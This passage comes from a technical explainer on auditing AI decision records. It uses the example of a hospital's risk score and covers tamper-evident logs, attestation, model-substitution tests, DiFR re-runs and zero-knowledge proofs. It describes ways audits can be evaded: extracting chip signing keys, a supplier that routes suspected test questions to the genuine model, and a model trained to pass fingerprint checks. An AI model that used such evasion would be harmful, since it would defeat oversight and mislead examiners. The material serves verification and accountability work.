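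The timing of deposits matters more than their price. With one root a day, an administrator who heard of the death in the afternoon could alter the record before midnight, and the root would then confirm the false version. Racioppi acknowledges this weakness and suggests shorter intervals, or a second party that signs along with the operator. Hourly roots would leave the administrator less than an hour to alter the record.

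The underlying technique, the Merkle tree, already protects public logs of billions of website certificates, but the versions for AI systems are much less mature. Agent Flight Recorder is a prototype of about 1,500 lines of code, which its developers tested on artificial workloads and on 38 events from real coding agents. It took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to record a typical event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for an ordinary log. At that size, a year of the hospital's entries would fill about 100 megabytes, not counting the notes themselves. Mandato is still under construction, and Racioppi has published a plan for measuring it but no results.

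### False entries and missing ones

A Merkle tree protects false records as well as true ones, so if a record's version label was wrong when the hospital saved it, the tree would preserve the error. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that records whatever model name, user and time the calling software supplies, without checking them. An intruder who controls the server can also write false entries from then on, all with correct hashes.

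Preventing changes to an entry still has some value when the entry is false. If the hospital has committed to a version label and an old backup later contradicts it, the hospital cannot quietly change its record to match.

Missing entries are harder to detect. If the scoring server failed overnight, the chain would link the last record of the evening to the first of the morning, and nothing would look wrong. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals. Zhang seeks it only for actions that pass through the recording software, and does not cover an attacker with full control of the computer, which the example hospital's own administrator has.

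One partial answer is to make the recorder hard to bypass. In Mandato's design, every request from an AI agent passes through a recording proxy, and the outside tools refuse requests from anywhere else. An agent therefore could not avoid the log, though an organisation that controlled both the proxy and the tools could.

### Numbering events before they happen

Numbering records consecutively helps expose deletions. If someone removes 40 records from the middle of the log, 40 numbers are missing. Renumbering the remaining records would change their hashes, so they would no longer match a root that an outsider already holds. Beshane's prototype checks the sequence whenever it restarts and rejects a log with a gap.

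If software numbers each record as it writes it, an event it never recorded leaves no gap in the numbers. The event needs a number before the software records it, preferably from a different system. If a hospital's admissions desk numbered each patient on arrival, and the patient's score had to carry that number, a night without scores would leave a run of numbers with no scores attached. Medicare's WISeR programme has this protection when Medicare's own claims system numbers a request before the reviewing company decides it. Because the hospital runs its own admissions system, it would also have to commit to the list of arrivals before anyone knew which patients would do badly.

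### Receipts from the other side

Another approach is to get evidence from whoever received the AI system's action. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a system called Sello for AI agents that use outside services. Suppose an agent orders a medicine from a pharmacy. The pharmacy's computer would:

1. write a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the request and the reply, the result and the time;
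2. encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it;
3. sign the encrypted receipt with the pharmacy's own key;
4. add it to a public transparency log.

The agent cannot forge or alter this receipt because it does not have the pharmacy's key. The owner can later find all the receipts linked to the agent's authorisation and compare them with the agent's log. If an order appears only in the pharmacy's receipts, the agent's log left it out.

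Each receipt is 467 bytes and takes about 0.45 milliseconds to create, and an owner could check 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds. Figuera measured these times on a laptop with a simulated log, so they leave out network delays. The larger obstacle is that services gain nothing by issuing receipts, and Figuera puts Sello's adoption in 2026 at zero.

The scheme also has gaps. A pharmacy that belongs to the hospital is hardly independent, and one that colludes with the agent's host can sign false receipts. The keeper of the public log could return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten would pass every check. To rule this out, the owner would have to download the whole log or have services send receipts to several logs.

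Figuera designed Sello for an owner whose agent runs on somebody else's computers. If a hospital rented an agent from a supplier, the receipts would protect the hospital against false logs from the supplier. They would do less for a patient's family, because the hospital would hold the key needed to read them. They would not have helped in the dead patient's case, because the system sent no alert and so nobody received anything to sign for.

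### Comparing the log with outside records

An examiner can also look for omissions without new technology, by comparing the log with records that other organisations keep for their own reasons. For example, a pharmacy keeps records of orders so that it can be paid, and a bank's payment network keeps records of transfers. If the log lists 10,000 loans that an AI system helped to approve and the payment records show 10,020, the examiner can ask about the 20 loans missing from the log.

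These comparisons work best for decisions that lead to a further action. A refused loan produces no payment, and a patient whose score triggers no alert may get no new prescription. For such cases the examiner needs a list of everyone whose case went to the system, whatever it decided. At the example hospital, bills to insurers would show most admissions. Some mismatches will have innocent causes, such as cancelled admissions or patients who moved between wards before the model ran.

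The comparison should cover every case where possible. If 40 of the 200,000 records were missing, an examiner who checked 300 admissions at random would have about a 6 per cent chance of finding any gap. A sample works much better if it concentrates on the cases that an operator has most reason to hide. If 2,000 of the patients died and all 40 missing records were theirs, checking 150 of the deaths at random would find at least one gap about 96 per cent of the time. Checking all 2,000 deaths by computer would find every gap.

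### Storing the record before acting

Some records are lost by accident. A computer normally holds new data in memory for a moment before writing it to disk. If the power fails in that moment, the AI system may already have acted, but the record of its action will be lost.

Beshane built a prototype that can withhold each decision until the disk confirms it has stored the record. It then releases the decision with a signed receipt. Anyone who keeps the receipt can later challenge the operator to produce the matching record, so the ward's computer, or preferably someone outside the hospital, should hold a copy.

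Waiting for the disk is safer but makes the system much slower. On an Apple M4 Pro computer running four tasks at once, the prototype handled 27,193 requests a second without waiting, with a typical delay of 142 microseconds. When it waited, it handled about 242 a second, with a typical delay of 16 milliseconds. Running more tasks at once did not help, because the prototype stores records one at a time to keep them in order.

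A delay of 16 milliseconds would barely affect the example hospital, which produces a score about every two and a half minutes. At 242 scores a second, the prototype could store a year of the hospital's scores in 14 minutes. The delay would be too long for a trading firm that competes in microseconds, and for some equipment that protects a power grid. For such systems, Beshane's faster mode at least issues a receipt marking the record as not yet safe.

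The prototype also stops altogether if it cannot write to the disk. That protects the evidence but could harm patients, because a storage fault could stop a ward's alerts. A hospital might sensibly let the alerts continue and record the fault somewhere else.

The measurements come from one machine that applied a simple text-matching rule, not an AI model. Beshane deserves some credit for disclosing that the released prototype of an earlier published version of the system did not reproduce the performance claimed for it, and rebuilt the system for that reason.

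### Keeping signatures valid for decades

A patient injured at birth may sue as an adult, so a hospital may have to prove that a record is genuine 20 years after making it. A signature alone is not reliable for that long, because the certificate linking the key to the hospital expires, and someone may steal the key or find a way to forge signatures of that type. A forger could then sign a false root and backdate it to 2026, and the signature alone would not reveal the fraud.

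This problem became more urgent on 2 December 2026, when the US National Security Agency told those responsible for the country's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. The NSA (2026) said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use.

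Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

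Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithms are at risk. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded from the NSA's technical advice that a widely used family of signatures based on 256-bit elliptic curves is "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The family includes Ed25519, which both Sello and Beshane's prototype use. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already recommended the alternatives that Valsorda treats as a clue. The joint statement, which came after both pieces, does not settle the question.

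The hashes are probably safe. One of NIST's post-quantum standards, SLH-DSA, builds its signatures entirely from hash functions and can use SHA-256. If the findings do not break that standard, they are unlikely to include a practical way to alter a record without changing its SHA-256 hash. A regulator that has kept a root in its own files since 2026 could therefore still detect an altered score, even if anyone could forge the hospital's signature.

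The hospital can protect records that depend on signatures by timestamping them again before the old signing method fails. It gathers the old root, its signature and timestamp, and the certificates needed to check them. It then hashes the whole bundle and obtains a new timestamp from an authority that signs with a newer algorithm. Suppose it does this in January 2027 and someone learns to forge the old signatures in 2030. The new timestamp proves that the old signature existed in 2027, when nobody could have forged it. The hospital must repeat the process before the newer algorithm weakens.

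If only the signature algorithm is weak, the hospital needs to timestamp just the roots and their old timestamps again, and one new timestamp can cover many years of them. If the hash function is failing, the hospital must hash every original record with a new function and build a new tree. Timestamping the old root again would not be enough, because a forger might be able to find a different record that matches it. The Evidence Record Syntax, an internet standard from 2007, sets out both procedures. A computer can easily hash two million records, ten years of the hospital's scores, but the hospital must still have them, and privacy law may have required it to delete some.

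Re-stamping has to happen before a break, because a later timestamp proves only that the bundle existed on that later date, when a forger could already have made it. The December findings make this deadline uncertain, because Anthropic and OpenAI are not publishing exactly when they made them, and someone else may have found the same weaknesses earlier. An operator with important records signed by older methods therefore has good reason to re-stamp them now and to deposit the roots with a regulator, so that the date does not depend on any signature.

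Newer algorithms can fail too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The attack affected no systems in use. The NSA advises organisations to list everything that depends on particular algorithms and to buy systems that can switch to new ones. It warns that signature methods built into chips and firmware, the basic software inside a device, may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. A hospital can re-stamp its archive from an ordinary computer, but a grid recorder or a weapon that signs its own data with a fixed algorithm may need new hardware.

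## Showing which model ran, and running it again

A deposited hash can prove that nobody has changed a record, but a record that names the wrong model will pass the same check. To find out which model produced a score, an examiner can instead use a signed statement from the chip that ran the model about what it loaded, statistical tests that compare a service's outputs with those of the model its provider claims to run, or a re-run to check whether the saved model still gives the recorded output.

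### How attestation works

Attestation is a statement, signed by a hardware chip, about the software it has loaded. It depends on a protected area of the processor, known as a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts this area's memory so that even the computer's own administrator should be unable to read or change it. At the example hospital, attestation would work like this:

1. An examiner approves a version of the scoring software and its weights, and keeps a hash of each.
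2. When the server starts, the processor hashes the software it loads into the protected area. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
3. The scoring software loads the 14-gigabyte weights file, hashes it and adds the hash to the statement.
4. The examiner sends a random number, which the software also adds, so that the hospital cannot reuse an old statement.
5. The processor signs the statement with a secret key that originates in the factory and should never leave the chip.
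6. The examiner checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, then compares the hashes with those of the approved version.

A server with NVIDIA's AI chips needs two attestations, one from the main processor covering the software and one from the AI chip covering its own state (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*).

A statement made at startup shows what the server loaded that morning, but contains nothing about any patient. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new statement for every output, containing hashes of the model, the input and the reply. For the patient who died, it would link the exact note and weights to the score of 0.31, so the version label in the log would hardly matter.

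Attestation cannot show that the note was complete or the score accurate. It also misses an intruder who exploits a bug in the running software, because the attack does not change the measurements the processor took at startup.

A failed check can have an innocent cause. NVIDIA has warned that some of its Hopper chips may fail attestation after a legitimate memory repair, because the repair changes the chip's measurements and older drivers do not recognise the new ones. An examiner should rule out such causes before accusing anyone of tampering.

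### The cost of protected hardware

Published measurements of the slowdown range from about 1 to 40 per cent, mostly because of differences in software. On NVIDIA's B200 chips, Asad and Grunseid found that well-configured systems lost about 1 to 3 per cent of their speed when running models, while standard software could lose 30 to 40 per cent. The chip calculates as fast as before, but encrypted communication causes a delay of about 12 microseconds each time the main processor gives it a new task. Software that bundles small tasks together largely avoids this delay. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, and they did not measure how long attestation itself takes.

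The older H100 chip has produced less favourable results. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested a model with 7 billion weights, the same size as the example hospital's. The server produced 17.7 per cent more text per second without protection than with it. For a larger model, the difference was 21.1 per cent. They suggest reserving 15 to 25 per cent extra capacity as a starting point. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured losses of only 4 to 8 per cent on the H100, which shrank as the chip handled more requests at once. Attestation software seems to add little to these figures. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports no further slowdown from it once the server was running in protected mode.

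None of this would be a problem for a hospital that produces one score every two and a half minutes, but a supplier that serves millions of customers would have to buy more chips.

### Audits inside protected hardware

Protected hardware can also help when an auditor and a supplier do not trust each other. The auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that the supplier cannot train the model on them, and the supplier does not want the auditor to copy its weights. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, each side encrypts its material and sends it to the protected area, which runs the test. It releases only the overall result and a signed statement containing the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Anyone who later uses the model can check that it has the same hash as the one the auditor tested.

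Their prototype ran a model with 8 billion weights on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 on an unprotected AI chip. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of 12 cents. Memory limits also forced them to compress the model by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. The compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the original, so an auditor who tests the compressed model is not quite testing the original. Schnabl and colleagues expect protected AI chips to remove most of the extra cost.

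They suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such statements in court after an accident to prove that the model driving the car had passed its audit. The statements would also expose honest mistakes, such as a technician installing the wrong version.

### Attacks on attestation

All of this depends on the signing key staying inside the chip. In 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues reported in *TEE.fail* that they had extracted signing keys from Intel machines that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. They needed physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment. With such a key, an attacker can sign a false statement about any software. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI software with no protection, by presenting a statement from a different computer.

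Two other attacks that year, WireTap and Battering RAM, had targeted servers with an older type of memory. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* reports that the equipment costs about $1,000 for WireTap and under $50 for Battering RAM.

The manufacturers do not regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this kind are outside the scope of its protection. AMD gave the same reason for planning no countermeasures in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot fix its current processors with an update, because the weakness lies in how the hardware encrypts memory.

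The manufacturers' position is reasonable for the customers they had in mind, who rent computers in a guarded data centre and worry about other tenants or a dishonest administrator. It is much less reassuring when the organisation under suspicion owns the computer. The example hospital keeps its server in its own building, so it has both a motive to forge a statement and physical access to the chip. If it rented a protected server from a large cloud company instead, it would need that company's help to forge the statement, and the company would have little interest in the case. Some services have begun checking that a chip is in a known data centre before they trust it.

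Attackers can sometimes forge attestation reports without physical access to the machine. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that a flaw in AMD processors, called Fabricked, let a malicious cloud host do this. Outsiders may also struggle to find such flaws in AI chips, because NVIDIA's protection is proprietary and hard to study, as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu et al., 2025) notes.

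A hospital can make its statements more convincing by including them in the records whose root it deposits every hour. Someone who extracted the signing key years later could still sign false statements, but could not add them to the records covered by the old roots.

### Testing a service from its outputs

If a supplier runs the model on its own computers and offers no attestation, an outsider can still test the model's identity by sending it questions and studying the replies. Suppliers have a financial reason to substitute a smaller or compressed model, which costs less to run. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. Of the 24 model endpoints they tested, 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 per cent through the official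 service and about 37 per cent through the resellers. Most of the resellers were anonymous, so the results are weak evidence about suppliers that sign contracts with hospitals.

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models usually gave their family name but could seldom state their size or whether they had been compressed. A hidden instruction could often make them give another name. The researchers also trained software to recognise a model's writing style, but its accuracy in telling compressed models from the originals stayed near 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

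More sensitive tests compare the replies with what the genuine model would probably have written. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, run a trusted copy of the claimed model and measure how surprising each reply is to it. For each token, they take the negative logarithm of the probability that the trusted copy gives it, and subtract the average value expected at that point. They add up these differences to get S, add up the expected variances to get V, and calculate:

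z = S / √V

A genuine reply should have a z near 0, and a reply from another model will often contain words that push z higher. Honest suppliers also choose different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks words, and this shifts z for all the replies together. The test therefore first finds the temperature at which the z values add up to roughly zero, then counts the replies with z above 3. With 200 replies, it raises an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold of 5 to 8, depending on the model and the length of the replies.

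An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one AI chip. For each of 26 services that appeared honest, at most 6.9 per cent of audits raised a false alarm. The table shows the share of audits that detected a service claiming to run Qwen3.8-27B but taking 10 per cent of its replies from another model.

| Substitute model | Replies of up to 30 tokens | Replies of up to 400 tokens |
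|---|---|---|
| A different company's model | 100% | 100% |
| A smaller model from the same family | 83% | 99% |
| The previous release, from an outside supplier | 33% | 69% |
| The previous release, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

Doubling the number of requests to 400 raised the 33 per cent to 62 per cent but did not help in the worst case, and Mei and colleagues do not explain why that case was so hard. Services running models compressed to 4 bits also passed the test when replies were short. The test flagged another service, which may have been running the right model, in 79 to 99 per cent of audits because the service added its own instructions to every request.

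Lighter compression is even harder to detect. None of the methods in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reliably detected versions of the Gemma and Mistral models that stored their weights in 8 bits. If a model produces a risk score, light compression could move some patients across the alert threshold.

When the weights are secret, an auditor can instead compare the suspect service with the official one. *KBF* (2026) fingerprints each model by the limits of its knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions tried and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a service with itself. Sixteen comparisons are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a method with a true rate of 17 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of raising no false alarms.

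A supplier determined to cheat can defeat many of these tests. Cai and colleagues describe a supplier that recognises likely test questions and sends only those to the genuine model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites research in which a weaker model, after suitable training, passed fingerprint tests meant to expose it. Auditors therefore do better to test with questions that look like ordinary work.

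Even a successful test covers only the period in which the auditor ran it and cannot show which model scored a patient last year. A score such as 0.31 also contains far less information than a paragraph of text, so an examiner who had only scores would need many of them to detect that one model had been substituted for another.

### What a re-run needs

A re-run feeds the saved input to the saved model to check whether it produces the recorded output. This gives direct evidence about the disputed decision, but only if the operator kept everything that affected the output.

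| What to save | Why the examiner needs it |
|---|---|
| The weights, and the files that split text into tokens | A version label may now point to different files |
| The exact text the model received | Staff may have edited the note, or software may have cut it short |
| The prompt and all settings | A small change in wording can change the score |
| The random seed, the number that starts the software's random choices | A different seed can lead to different words |
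| Software versions, and the type and number of chips | Each can affect how the computer rounds its results |
| Documents the system looked up | Someone may have updated or deleted them |
| Replies from other software | A laboratory system may return newer results today |

The example hospital needs only some of these. Its model doesn't look anything up, and it calculates a score without choosing words at random, so there is no seed to save. If the average note were 10 kilobytes, a year of inputs would fill 2 gigabytes, a seventh the size of the weights file.

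### Why the same input can give a different output

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but they perform billions of such operations for each output.

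Different chips and software add numbers in different orders. Even the same chip can vary the order, because servers usually process several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. If another patient's request had arrived at the same moment, the last digits of the dead patient's score might have been different. Some large models send each token through only part of the network, and the other requests in the batch can also influence which part.

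These tiny differences can grow when a model writes text. If two words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can decide which one the software picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely word, and produced 80 different answers.

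The same company showed that engineers can remove much of this variation by making the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The results then match exactly if the model, the software and the type of chip stay the same. Mei and colleagues made their own test exactly repeatable by processing one reply at a time with fixed calculation methods.

Handling requests one by one slows down a busy supplier, but the example hospital would hardly notice the delay, so it has little reason not to make its scores exactly repeatable. It would have to keep a working chip of the same type for as long as a lawsuit is possible.

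### Does 0.31 come back?

Suppose the hospital did not take these precautions. An examiner checks that the saved weights match the hash in the record, runs the saved note on a newer chip, and gets 0.3129. The hospital logged 0.31, so the score appears to match.

Comparing scores rounded to two decimal places is a poor test, though. Scores of 0.3149 and 0.3151 are almost identical but round to 0.31 and 0.32, while 0.3051 and 0.3149 both round to 0.31 although they are almost 0.01 apart. The hospital should therefore save the unrounded score, and the examiner should decide how large a difference counts as a mismatch before looking at the disputed case.

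The examiner could set that limit by running 1,000 undisputed notes through the correct model on several types of chip and with different batch sizes. If the largest difference between scores for the same note were 0.002, the examiner might treat anything above 0.003 as a mismatch. The examiner should then run the same notes through other models, such as a compressed copy or the previous version. If most of their scores were also within 0.003 of the correct model's, a match for one patient would be weak evidence of which model had run, and the examiner would have to compare the average difference over many patients.

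Even a rounding difference can change whether the alert fires when a score is close to the threshold of 0.40. If a recorded score of 0.3995 became 0.4005 in the re-run, the re-run would still support the record, but it would also show that the alert had depended on rounding. The dead patient's score was too far from 0.40 for rounding to have affected the alert.

A mismatch can help reveal how the original run differed. If the full note gave 0.52 but its first 2,000 words alone gave 0.31, the software had probably cut off the rest, which might have contained the warning signs. An examiner could try older versions of the model and prompt in the same way. But with enough attempts, a wrong combination might give 0.31 by chance, so the examiner should test any explanation on other patients' notes from the same week.

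The hospital could use the same freedom to edit the note until the model returned 0.31. The examiner can rule this out only if the hospital committed to the input before the dispute. Even an exact match does not prove that the score was medically sound, because a bad model's errors will recur when it is run again.

### Checking written answers with DiFR

Many systems write text, such as a summary of a patient's notes or reasons for refusing a loan. An examiner who reran such a system and compared the two texts would find too many harmless differences. Karvonen and colleagues designed DiFR ("divergence from reference") to distinguish these from real faults.

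The examiner runs a trusted copy of the model on the original input and the whole recorded answer in one pass, calculating at each position which token the copy would have chosen next. A difference at one word therefore doesn't affect the comparison at later words. This is also faster than writing the answer again, because the chip can process all the tokens in parallel.

Random choices need one more step. The model gives every possible token i a number ℓ(i), which is higher for likelier tokens. Common software adds random noise g(i), multiplied by the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total:

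z(i) = ℓ(i) + T × g(i)

The random seed determines the noise, so an examiner with the same seed can reproduce it. DiFR then subtracts the recorded token's total from the highest total. This gap is zero if the trusted copy would have picked the same token. If the highest total is 5.50 and the recorded token's total is 5.48, the gap of 0.02 probably comes from rounding, but a gap of 3.40 would be hard to explain that way. DiFR caps extreme gaps, averages them over many tokens, and compares the average with the range from honest runs on different equipment.

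Karvonen and colleagues tested three models, each with at least 7 billion weights, using 2,000 prompts and answers of up to 512 tokens. When both sides ran the model correctly, over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. The researchers measured detection by how often a faulty batch of tokens would score worse than a correct one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing. Detection was hardest with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights. For a model compressed to 4 bits, the figure was above 99.9 per cent with 300 tokens. For a subtler fault, where only the model's working memory was stored in 8 bits, it was 92 per cent with 300 tokens and 99.8 per cent with 3,000. If the supplier only raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, it was 77 per cent even with 10,000 tokens, though a different way of averaging may catch some of these small faults.

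With DiFR, the supplier's only extra work is recording the seed, and the examiner needs one pass through the model for each answer. Evidence builds up slowly because even a faulty model often picks the right token. DiFR is therefore better at checking a supplier's work over a week than at proving that one short answer came from the right model.

A second version, Activation-DiFR, can work with far less text. While the model runs, the operator saves a short fingerprint of the numbers inside the network, and the examiner later compares it with one from the trusted copy. Two tokens were enough to detect compression to 4 bits with over 99.9 per cent accuracy on the same measure. This could suit a system that returns only a score, though the example hospital would first have to test the method on scores. At 32 bytes for each patient, the hospital would need 6.4 megabytes of storage a year. The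 fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it, because a dishonest operator could produce an answer by other means and then run the genuine model over it.

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tried DiFR on five public services offering the same Llama model. They requested the most likely word every time so that they wouldn't need the seeds. Two services closely matched their advertised configurations. The other three differed more, but two of them used an older prompt format, which may explain much of the difference. As with attestation, a mismatch is a reason to ask the supplier for an explanation before accusing it of dishonesty. A dishonest supplier could also run the advertised configuration only for requests of this kind, so checking ordinary traffic requires the seeds.

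DiFR requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on a model whose weights are secret without the supplier's help. Suppliers have their own reasons to run such checks. For example, Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that a fault in its service had degraded its models' answers for weeks before anyone found it.

### How many records to re-run

An examiner who doubts the records in general can re-run a random sample. Suppose a share p of the records is bad, meaning that a re-run would not reproduce the output. The chance that one randomly chosen record is good is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one bad record, the examiner needs this to be no more than 0.05:

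(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives the smallest sample:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If 1 per cent of the records are bad, n is 298.1, so the examiner needs 299 re-runs. If 0.1 per cent are bad, the examiner needs 2,995. In general, n is roughly 3 divided by p. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 299 re-runs would be enough for a hospital with 200,000 scores or a bank with 20 million decisions if 1 per cent of the records were bad.

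The formula assumes that re-running a bad record always exposes it. If this works only half the time, because the wrong model often gives nearly the right score, the examiner needs 598 re-runs instead of 299. The examiner must also choose the sample, and do so after the operator has committed to its records. Otherwise the operator could repair the chosen records before they are checked.

If the re-run of an accurate record differed from the original by more than the limit once in 1,000 times, a sample of 2,995 accurate records would produce about three false alarms. The examiner would have to investigate each of them.

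At one re-run a second, 299 re-runs would take about five minutes and 2,995 about 50 minutes. The example hospital's entire year would take roughly 56 hours on a single machine. For a system this small, an examiner might as well re-run everything, which would also catch a handful of bad records that a sample would probably miss.

### When a re-run is impossible

The world an AI agent acts on changes between one run and the next. Suppose a hospital's agent checked the pharmacy's stock, found a medicine missing and ordered a substitute. A month later the medicine is back in stock, so the same agent with the same instructions would behave differently. Running it again on the live system might also place a second order.

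If the hospital saved every reply the agent received, an examiner could replay them in a sealed copy of the system, as long as the agent made the same requests. If a rounding difference led it to look up another medicine, there would be no saved reply, and the pharmacy's computer would no longer have the stock level from the day of the original run.

The examiner can avoid this problem by checking one step at a time, much as DiFR checks one token at a time. At each step, the examiner gives the trusted model the recorded history up to that point and compares the model's next action with the recorded one. This can support the claim that the recorded model made the recorded choices. It cannot show what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, because the record contains only the replies to what the agent did.

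Once a supplier withdraws a hosted model, an operator who saved every input and setting still cannot run it again without the weights, which operators rarely have. Suppliers may also close. Four of the 17 reselling services that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the end of the study.

A supplier that kept the old weights could still rerun the case for an examiner if its contract or a court required it to. Running it inside protected hardware would let the examiner confirm the hash of the weights without seeing them. But the hash would be convincing only if the supplier had committed to it when the model was in use. If the supplier made no such commitment and the weights are gone, the examiner has to rely on evidence the supplier produced at the time, such as a signed attestation or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was done as stated without revealing its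 secret parts.

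## Cryptographic proofs that a computation was done as stated

Suppose the dead patient's score had come from a supplier that ran the model on its own servers and kept the weights secret. The supplier wants to show that its model returned 0.31, but privacy law may stop the hospital from showing the patient's note to an examiner. With a zero-knowledge proof, the examiner can check the score without seeing the weights or the note. The supplier gives the examiner a commitment to the weights, a commitment to the exact text the model received, the score, and a proof that running the agreed program on the committed weights and text gives 0.31.

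### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Such proofs rely on random tests that catch a wrong calculation without repeating it. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The supplier claims that A × B is a matrix C with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last entry should be 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50, not 51.

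The examiner could find the error by redoing the multiplication, but the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper test in the 1970s. The examiner picks a random column of numbers, r, and checks whether

A(Br) = Cr

If C is correct, A(Br) always equals Cr. With r = (1, 1), Br is (11, 15), so A(Br) is (41, 93). But Cr is (41, 94), so C is wrong.

An unlucky choice of r can miss the error. With r = (1, 0), the zero cancels the second column of C, where the error is, and both sides equal (19, 43). If the examiner picks each entry of r as 0 or 1 at random, this false C passes half the time, and no false C passes more often. Twenty separate tests reduce the chance of passing them all to about one in a million.

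Choosing the entries of r from a larger set of numbers reduces the number of tests needed. Let D be the difference between AB and C. If C is wrong, at least one entry of D is not zero. Whatever the other entries of r are, at most one value of the entry that multiplies this nonzero entry can make that row of Dr equal zero. An examiner who picks each entry of r at random from m possible values therefore misses an error with probability at most 1/m, so a single test with a million possible values is about as reliable as the twenty tests above.

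The test saves more computation as the matrices get larger. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, a typical width for a model with 7 billion weights, recomputing the product takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the test takes about 50 million.

The supplier must commit to C before it learns r. If it knew r would be (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column of C.

### From one product to a whole network

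Freivalds's test checks only one product, and the examiner has to see the matrices. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a November analysis of where proof costs go, describe the parts that most systems add to cover a whole network:

1. Engineers convert the model's numbers to whole numbers, and do all the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime. This gives exact results, so two sides of an equation either match or don't.
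2. The supplier commits to the weights. It does this once and reuses the commitment for every proof.
3. The supplier runs the model on the input and commits to the intermediate values, such as the output of each layer.
4. For the matrix products, it uses a method called sumcheck, described below.
5. For operations such as exponentials, it proves that each pair of input and output appears in a table that both sides agreed beforehand.
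6. It opens the commitments at a few random points, so that the examiner can check that all the parts refer to the same data.

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of many terms, for example 4,096. Sumcheck lets the supplier prove that such a sum equals v. The supplier splits the terms in half and sends a short formula g, where g(0) is the total of one half and g(1) the total of the other. The examiner checks that g(0) + g(1) = v, then picks a random number s. The supplier must then prove that g(s) is the total of a new list, half as long, made by combining the two halves using s. They repeat these steps until, after 12 rounds, a single term is left, which the examiner checks against the commitments.

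If v is false, the supplier has to send a false g. For a matrix product, g is quadratic, and two different quadratic formulas agree at no more than two points. At a random s, the false g therefore almost always gives another false total, which the supplier then has to defend. If the prime is 61 bits long, the chance that a false v goes undetected through all 12 rounds is about one in 10¹⁷. One sumcheck can cover a random combination of all the entries in C, similar to the way Freivalds's test uses r.

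The examiner doesn't have to be present. In most practical systems, the supplier computes each "random" number by hashing everything it has sent so far. The supplier cannot predict the hash before fixing its answers, and anyone can check the finished file later.

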